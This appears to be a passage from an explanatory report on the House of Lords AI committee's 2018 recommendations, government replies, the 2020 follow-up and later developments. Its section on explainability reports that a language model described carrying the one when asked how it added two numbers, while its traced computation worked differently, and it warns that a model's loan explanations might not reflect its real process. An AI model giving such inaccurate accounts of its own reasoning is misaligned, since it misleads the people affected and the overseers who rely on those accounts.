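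The lender could instead change one fact and run the network again. If the estimate falls to 9% when the debt is £6,000, the lender can truthfully say that a smaller debt would have secured the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation. In the UK's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), the health department recommended counterfactuals as one way around the problem.

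A counterfactual is useful, and anyone with access to the network can check it, but it is incomplete. The estimate might also fall to 9% if the applicant lived in another postcode, where most residents belong to a different ethnic group. The lender could explain the effect of the debt and leave out the effect of the postcode, which the applicant might challenge as discrimination.

A decision tree would easily pass the committee's test because it is a short series of questions, such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment, and those questions explain its decision. But if the tree is less accurate than the network, the lender will turn away more people who would have repaid.

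The health department objected to how broad the rule was for a similar reason. Many important medical uses of AI, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning, and the government feared that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients part of their care. Some witnesses also thought it unrealistic to expect more of AI than of people, whose decisions can be just as hard to understand. Experts from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, regardless of how they work inside.

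Testing is a good alternative for a system that reads scans, because patients mostly need it to be right. It is less help to someone refused a loan, because even if a test shows that the network is right 95% of the time, the applicant wants to know whether this refusal was one of the mistakes.

The rule would also have covered cases that data protection law missed. The safeguards in the bill then before Parliament applied only to significant decisions made solely by machines. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, pointed out that few highly significant decisions are fully automated. For example, software may help social workers detect child abuse, but a person makes the final decision. The committee's wording covers any system that could have a substantial impact, so a lender could not avoid the rule by having a clerk approve the network's recommendations.

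A current language model could pass the test only if the test is interpreted loosely. If asked why it had recommended refusing the loan, the model would write a fluent and plausible answer that might well satisfy the applicant, but the answer might not describe what produced the recommendation.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a simple example of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a loan decision is far more complex than a two-digit sum.

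On a strict reading, the rule would keep language models out of many decisions that organisations might want to use them for. The government also recognises that AI systems are hard to understand. After the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the ability to understand such systems must improve along with their capabilities.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Opaque systems also create a problem for the courts. Kemp Little explained that liability usually depends on what behaviour people could reasonably expect and what harm they could foresee, and both are harder to establish when nobody knows how a system reached its decision. Reed trusted the courts to decide whether someone was liable, but admitted that the litigation could be "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, another law professor, replied that by then somebody would already have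 been harmed.

The committee could not tell whether the law needed to change. It asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, to find out as soon as possible. Ministers promised only that the new AI bodies would consider the issue and involve the Law Commission "as appropriate".

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The committee did not have time for a full inquiry into military AI, but it objected strongly to how the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system. The ministry called a system automated if it followed fixed rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict its output. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight.

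Other governments' definitions of autonomous weapons focused on how much control people kept. The United States defined them as weapons that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. Norway and the Holy See used similar definitions.

A drone might circle over an area, search for vehicles matching a stored description and attack one. It would be autonomous under the American definition because it selects its own target. Under the British definition it would probably be only automated, because it follows rules without understanding its commander's intentions. Witnesses disagreed about the Israeli Harpy, a real weapon of roughly this kind. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales considered it autonomous, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey thought it was a relatively simple computer system. Sharkey also said that arms manufacturers tended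 to exaggerate their products' autonomy in marketing and play it down at the United Nations.

The wording mattered because the ministry had stated in September 2017 that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, and that such systems might never exist. Under the ministry's definition, the UK could build the drone in the example without contradicting this statement. Sharkey told members that the definition was so demanding that it was effectively meaningless. The committee feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry" and thought the definition limited what the UK could contribute to international talks.

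The same uncertainty affects the AI Code, whose fifth principle would forbid signatories to build the drone under the American definition but might not under the British one. The committee took no position on an international ban, which the government opposed, arguing that existing law was adequate.

The committee asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world, and to convene military and AI experts to write it within eight months. This was difficult because other countries did not agree on a definition. France's required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, so it would exclude a drone that stayed in radio contact with its base. However, none of the foreign definitions that the committee collected required a weapon to understand intent.

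The UK Government replied in June 2018 that the ministry had "no plans to change" its definition, and noted that the UN's expert group had yet to agree on one. The Government did not answer the committee's argument that the British definition was making agreement harder.

A later Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, returned to the subject in December 2023 and complained that the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons at all. There was still no single internationally accepted definition either, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of the committee's findings. The committee proposed wording close to the American definition of 2018, under which a weapon would be fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

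In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), UK ministers again refused to adopt an official definition "at this time", and explained why more fully. They said campaigners and others tended to treat a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. A ban based on what a system could potentially do might also cover weapons that their operators never allowed to act autonomously, which ministers considered a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They instead promised meaningful human control throughout the life of every system. Computer Weekly reported that peers were divided between those who wanted much more caution and those who wanted fewer restraints so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

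The government's concern about a ban is reasonable if it expects hostile countries to ignore one. That concern also means the government deliberately chose not to give a definition, so another panel of experts would not solve the problem. The promise of human control does not strictly need a definition, because it applies to all military AI. But ministers also say that the right amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances, so it is hard for anyone outside the ministry to tell when ministers have broken the promise.

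In Anderson and Kumaran's exchange *Armed Conflict* (2026), a Foreign Office minister described British work on military AI at the UN and in NATO without mentioning a definition or a treaty. The following month, countries met in Geneva to consider negotiating new rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) described the weapons under discussion as able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, which is again close to the American definition. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement. In 2017 campaigners had counted 22 in favour of a narrower demand, a ban on fully autonomous weapons. After opposition from the United States and Russia, the conference agreed only to more talks and left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI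 killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

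## How did the government respond, and what did the 2020 follow-up find?

In their June 2018 reply, ministers rejected the committee's advice outright on only a few subjects, including autonomous weapons. The rest of the reply was friendlier but less definite. In a covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, called the report well-informed and said they were reassured that its recommendations matched what the government was already doing. Ministers answered many of the 74 recommendations by describing an existing programme.

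### The answers of June 2018

The UK Government did not label its answers as acceptances or refusals, so sorting them takes some judgement. It most clearly agreed with the committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate, which was easy to accept because it required no legislation. Ministers set up a working group to look for areas where regulation needed to adapt, and promised regulators a £10 million fund for new approaches to emerging technology. UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money, agreed that applicants for AI grants should consider how others might misuse their work. But it thought its existing review process could deal with this, so the committee's demand for a new funding condition changed little.

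Computing lessons were the best example of work already under way. The committee had asked for more urgency, and the Department for Education had put a programme out to tender in May 2018, with at least 40 regional hubs and training for up to 8,000 existing teachers, enough for one in every secondary school. The government's answer on visas was much weaker. Ministers again announced an increase in "exceptional talent" visas from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, which the committee had already welcomed but feared would not be enough.

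Ministers deferred the AI Code. They gave one general answer to the nine recommendations involving the planned advisory centre, the CDEI, saying that it would consult the public that summer and then choose its projects. The committee had wanted industry to tell consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them. Ministers said they would raise this with the new AI Council and leave it to individual businesses in the meantime. They were working with employers and trade unions on the National Retraining Scheme, but would not commit to the committee's proposal that industry match the public money, saying only that funding would be "an important consideration".

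Apart from the weapons definition, the government most clearly rejected the committee's proposal to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund at the state-owned British Business Bank for small, growing AI firms. Ministers said the fund was open to every sector and that they could not reserve any of it for one technology. The Department for Education also declined to add more ethics to the computing curriculum, having promised schools no further changes for the rest of that parliament.

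The government did not really answer the proposal for the National Audit Office to advise on regulators' resources. Ministers mentioned the £10 million fund and £9 million for the CDEI, but nobody could tell from either sum whether the Information Commissioner had enough staff for ordinary casework.

### The three new bodies

Much of the reply depended on organisations that were still being set up. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was to give ministers and regulators independent advice on the ethics of data and AI, and to help find gaps in the rules. The AI Council would bring together people from business, universities and the public sector to advise on skills, access to data and the wider use of AI. The Office for AI was a team of civil servants shared by the business and digital departments. It served as the council's secretariat and was responsible for carrying out the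 AI Sector Deal, a package of up to £950 million from government, industry and universities.

All three bodies could advise or coordinate, but none could make a company change its system. The committee had also asked ministers to make clear where people should take complaints about AI that were unrelated to data protection, but the government named no one in its reply to handle them.

### The debate of November 2018

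Peers debated the report and the government's reply on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones gave the government "a mixed scorecard". He welcomed its progress in setting up the CDEI, which was starting to study bias and the targeting of online messages. But he thought the Sector Deal was only the start of a national policy, and he found the Department for Education defensive about skills shortages.

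Viscount Chandos complained, with some justification, that a paragraph on research funding scattered "numbers like confetti". Ministers had put the new money in the Sector Deal at up to £525 million in one part of their reply and up to £603 million in another.

Lord Stevenson, speaking for the Labour opposition, could not work out from the government's reply how the new bodies related to each other or who was in charge of them. He also thought ministers had missed the purpose of the AI Code, which was to tell companies clearly what the country expected of them. He said ministers broadly accepted the committee's principles, but there were very few examples of action.

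During the debate, the Bishop of Oxford, who had served on the committee, asked the government to affirm the five principles that afternoon. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, wanted a full inquiry into autonomous weapons. Ministers were waiting for the UN's expert discussions, which he predicted would never end. Lord Hollick recalled that DeepMind had told visiting committee members that its health business would stay within the company and in London, but Google had absorbed the business the week before the debate.

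Lord Henley replied for the government. He arranged his speech around the four themes of an earlier official review of the AI industry, and much of it covered skills, visas and research spending. He expected the CDEI to publish its strategy the following spring and to look for gaps in regulation. He did not affirm the principles or agree to an inquiry on weapons, and he mentioned DeepMind only as one of the big names based in Britain. He thought the government had earned "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more.

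Henley also warned against regulating too early. He said that when the motor car arrived, governments made a man with a red flag walk in front of it, and soon found that this held the industry back. The story is a better argument against badly designed rules than against rules in general, because governments went on to introduce driving tests and speed limits.

### Who carried out the 2020 follow-up

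The Lords had set up the AI committee for a single inquiry, so it no longer existed and could not check whether ministers kept their promises. In 2019 the House's Liaison Committee, which oversees the work of the other committees, proposed sometimes holding follow-up hearings itself. The AI report was the first to be followed up this way, according to WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020).

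The follow-up drew on much less evidence than the 2018 inquiry. The Liaison Committee's chairman, Lord McFall, wrote to the government in January 2020, and Solloway (2020), the science minister, sent a long progress report that August. Members then held three hearings on the morning of 14 October. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020) lists Michael Wooldridge and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had co-led the government's review of the AI industry, among the witnesses at the first hearing. The heads of the CDEI and of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies data and AI, appeared at the second with the deputy Information Commissioner, and ministers appeared at the third.

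Five of the 12 members present had sat on the original committee, so they were partly judging how well the government had followed advice they had helped write. Their earlier role helped them remember what they had asked for, but made them less likely to conclude that a recommendation had been a mistake. One of the five, the Bishop of Oxford, also worked with the CDEI.

### What had improved

The follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December 2020. The Liaison Committee praised the government for creating a well-considered range of bodies to advise it over the long term. The government could also show progress on skills, as it was funding 1,000 new PhDs at 16 training centres and 2,500 places on courses to help graduates of other subjects move into AI and data science.

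The Office for AI had also worked with the Government Digital Service and the Alan Turing Institute on a guide to using AI responsibly in the public sector. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute had drafted guidance on explaining AI decisions, similar to the advice on intelligibility that the 2018 committee had wanted from the CDEI.

Data trusts were proving harder. A data trust is an independent body that decides who may use data that several organisations have collected, and for what purpose. For example, a food company might hesitate to give its safety records to a competitor but let a neutral steward release them to researchers. The government funded three pilots in early 2019. Lawyers working on them concluded that a trust was the wrong legal structure and that a company or a set of contracts would work better, which made the name "data trust" misleading.

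In 2018 the committee recommended a dedicated competition, open to applicants by spring 2019, to develop tools for checking whether training data represented the whole population. The government recognised the problem of bias in its first reply but did not address the competition. When the Liaison Committee asked again in 2020, Solloway listed other research programmes, including £33.7 million for trustworthy autonomous systems, but did not say whether anyone had considered the competition.

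### Where the Liaison Committee found complacency

The use of AI was spreading in the meantime. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the follow-up cited some police forces' use of facial recognition and projects begun in response to COVID-19. The Liaison Committee thought ministers were too passive about explaining such uses of data to the public, and warned that workers could be unprepared for changes in the job market.

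The 2020 follow-up's main criticism was of coordination between departments, and ministers' evidence supported it. Amanda Solloway told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that she had asked for a chart of responsibilities because "I was not quite sure where everything sat cross-departmentally". Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, agreed that the chart looked complicated but saw the spread of responsibilities as a strength if departments worked well together. Lord Stevenson had asked two years earlier who was in charge, and the division of responsibilities had become no simpler since.

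There was also little sign of the search for gaps in the law that the 2018 committee had asked the Office for AI to lead. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether there were any early candidates for new regulation. Lorna Gratton, the office's co-head, replied that she had no specific thoughts and that regulators were best placed to know what their own sectors needed. Dinenage said existing law was "sufficient for now".

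### From principles to practice

The Lords' recommendations on ethics changed the most after 2018. The first report proposed five principles and asked for a code. The House of Lords' *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) said it was time to move from deciding what the ethics were to instilling them in AI systems. The Liaison Committee asked the CDEI to publish national standards in two parts, one for people who develop AI and one for the businesses and policymakers who use it.

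Suppose a council buys software that picks out benefit claims for investigation. Everyone can agree that the software should be fair, but a useful standard would also have to specify which errors the supplier must measure, such as whether the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants from one ethnic group and 6% from another. The standard would also need to set how big a gap is acceptable and who must stop using the software if the gap is too big.

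The UK Government replied on 22 February 2021 in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers did not agree to national standards, but pointed to existing guidance for the public sector and promised to explore ways of making government algorithms more transparent. They could not commit the CDEI to standards because they were still considering its future functions. In 2018 they had also postponed a decision on the AI Code because the Centre was new.

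### The other recommendations and the 2021 reply

To improve coordination, the Liaison Committee recommended a Cabinet committee whose first task would be to commission a five-year AI strategy. In their reply, ministers promised neither the committee nor the strategy. They described how departments shared the work and said they were considering the AI Council's similar proposal for a strategy. The government later did publish a National AI Strategy, covering ten years, in September 2021.

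The Liaison Committee also asked for a Chief Data Officer to promote AI and the safe use of public data across government. Ministers instead named three senior digital leaders, none with that title. Two of them were at a new Central Digital and Data Office, which could do some of the work intended for a Chief Data Officer.

On public trust, the Lords wanted the government to actively explain how it used people's data and to speed up work on data trusts. Ministers agreed that trust was critically important. They cited their National Data Strategy, which aimed to help people become "responsible data citizens", and a £2.6 million project on sharing data to detect online harms. Most of this was research or consultation, and it would not by itself tell patients or benefit claimants how AI systems used their records.

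An unusually precise proposal was for the Information Commissioner's Office to prepare a course on the ethical use of data and AI for staff at other regulators, and roll it out by July 2021. The UK Government passed the idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, where a smaller group under the Information Commissioner's Office would study what training people needed. Ministers wrote that a course "may" follow, and did not accept the deadline. It was reasonable to ask regulators what they needed first, but the delay was somewhat at odds with a policy that relied on those regulators to handle AI.

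On jobs, the Lords asked the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk, and wanted a training scheme specifically to help people work alongside AI. Ministers instead offered general adult education through free college courses, flexible loans and a £2.5 billion National Skills Fund. The 2018 committee had hoped the National Retraining Scheme would help workers through decades of disruption, but it lasted about three years. Ministers merged it into the new fund in October 2020, the month of the hearings, and did not mention it in their reply.

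Ministers also cited a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 and create 133 million. The 2018 committee had called such numbers speculative. Even if the forecast had been accurate, a call-centre worker in Glasgow could not have used it to tell whether any of the new jobs would be nearby.

The government went further on immigration than the Lords had asked, replacing the "exceptional talent" visa with a Global Talent route that had no limit on numbers. It reported that the Ministry of Defence now used NATO's general definition of "autonomous", but still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

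The Liaison Committee kept the 2018 position on an AI law. It concluded that "cross-cutting regulation" could not currently deal with the problems AI posed, and that regulators in each sector were better placed to find the gaps. It therefore wanted more detailed standards than the 2018 committee had, but did not propose new powers to enforce them. By contrast, the European Commission proposed a general AI law for the EU four months later.

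Peers did not debate the follow-up until 25 May 2022, 17 months after its publication and six months before ChatGPT was released. According to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), Lord Clement-Jones opened the debate by stressing how quickly AI had developed during both inquiries and since. Lord Parkinson answered for the government that it had taken "important early steps" but that there was "still a huge amount more to do" (Hansard, 2022).

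### What remained by late 2026

None of the three bodies survived in its original form. Ministers disbanded the AI Council in 2023 and absorbed the Office for AI into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2024 they renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it as a team within that department. The CDEI had never produced the AI Code. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Central Digital and Data Office moved to the same department in January 2025. These changes brought at least some of the scattered responsibilities that had confused peers into one department.

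The government revived retraining under another name in June 2025, when it and several large technology companies promised to teach 7.5 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. This is closer to the partnership with industry that the 2018 committee wanted, but a short course in using AI tools is much less than the training someone needs for a new occupation.

The UK still had no general AI law in autumn 2026. After winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but ministers continued to rely mainly on existing regulators. Ministers had cited data protection safeguards in 2018 and 2020 as a reason not to legislate on AI. In 2025 Parliament loosened data protection law by allowing organisations to make significant decisions solely by machine in more circumstances, although people can still challenge those decisions and request a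 human review.

Some members of the 2018 committee acted without waiting for the government. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI authority that would coordinate regulators and look for gaps in regulation. The bill passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election, and he introduced it again in 2025. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without government support.

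In 2024, Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill that would require public bodies to assess the effects of automated decision systems before using them. His committee had proposed a voluntary code, but he now wanted legal duties for public services. He went further still by supporting a ban on superintelligence.
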